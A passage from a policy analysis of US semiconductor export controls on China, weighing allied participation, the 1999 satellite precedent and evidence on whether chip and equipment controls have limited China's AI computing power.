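| Nobody replaces the lost sales | 47% | 86% |
| Allied companies sell half as much again | 27% | 86% |
| Chinese companies also double their sales | 13% | 72% |

Allied participation matters most when China can easily replace US equipment. Under the assumptions that make replacement easiest, it raises the effect of the controls from 13% to 72%. Replacement also depends on foreign toolmakers' spare capacity, which changes over time. During the AI boom, toolmakers with full order books may have little equipment to sell to a new Chinese customer, so a US-only control would hurt China more than it would in a slump.

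The calculation leaves out smaller suppliers, such as Nikon and several Korean companies, and treats all machines as interchangeable, although a lithography machine cannot etch a wafer. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research in etching, so its machines could replace many American ones. A US-only ban on finished immersion DUV lithography machines would not reduce supply, because no American company makes them. China bought 90 of these machines in 2024, which is at least four years' supply at the 2021 and 2022 rate of 15 to 20 a year.

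One missing type of machine can matter more than a large share of total spending, and the Dutch refusal to export EUV machines is the best example. In 2019 Chinese factories were two generations behind the leading makers of advanced processors. McGuire says the gap has since grown to three, and that China still cannot mass-produce anything better than 7-nanometre chips. He helped design US export control policy, so he has a stake in its success, but others can check the technical claim. The United States could not have achieved the same result by controlling only its own companies.

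Allied expertise matters as well as allied machines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the restricted American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. This estimate is expert judgment rather than a measurement, but it explains why the gaps in allied rules on components and services worry US officials so much.

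### The satellite precedent

Critics of unilateral controls often cite satellites. In 1999 a US law moved commercial communications satellites and their parts onto the Munitions List, which put them under the much stricter rules for weapons. Leung and colleagues say this contributed to a fall in the US share of the world satellite component market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999.

Those dates do not support the claim. The fall ends in the year the law took effect, so the law can't have caused much of it. European companies were already catching up. The better evidence is from later years, when foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts and the Defense Department found that the controls had encouraged rivals abroad. In a law signed in January 2013, Congress let the President move commercial satellites back to the dual-use list, though not for exports to China.

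The satellite precedent fits some chipmaking equipment quite well. European companies could build a whole satellite, so customers who disliked American licences could buy from them instead. Tokyo Electron can similarly build an etching machine. The precedent fits EUV machines and the best AI chips poorly, because China has no comparable alternative supplier.

The satellite rules also covered nearly every destination. A French or Canadian company needed American permission to use an American part, even if it had no plans to sell to China, so customers in friendly countries had a strong reason to buy elsewhere. Most chip controls have focused on China and spared close allies. The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to the satellite rules, and so are the parts of the MATCH Act that would apply US law to machines made in allied countries.

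### Have the controls worked?

The best argument that the controls have worked is that they have limited China's computing power. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and a few smaller markets had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese customers could buy a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power they had from all sources. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI describes would replace only a small part of those purchases.

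IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* adds that controls on equipment have significantly set back China's efforts to make the chips itself. Anthropic argues something similar but accepts that Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from stricter controls, but the production figures do not rely on Anthropic's claims.

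Sceptics can reply that much of the American lead predates the controls. Nvidia designed better chips than Huawei before 2022, and TSMC was ahead of SMIC. The lead also lasts only while Washington chooses to protect it. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s. A million H200s would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. The rule is a good reason to doubt that the controls will keep working, but the estimate also implies that they have been keeping a lot of computing power out of China.

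Those who think the controls have backfired judge them by their longer-term effects. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unilateral rules push Chinese factories to buy from domestic and third-country toolmakers, which cuts American sales and speeds up Chinese progress. Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their share of the world market between 2020 and 2023. Chinese AI developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips. If that software becomes good enough, Nvidia may never win those customers back, even if the United States lifts every restriction.

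The Chinese toolmakers started from a very low base, however. Their share of the world market was still only 3.2% in 2023, and McGuire says a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than those of 2004. China was also trying to replace foreign suppliers long before the October 2022 rules, having set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so it was willing to protect its own chipmakers even when it could buy American. Its officials may have learned to do this from the controls, though, since Washington had stopped the same sales only three months earlier.
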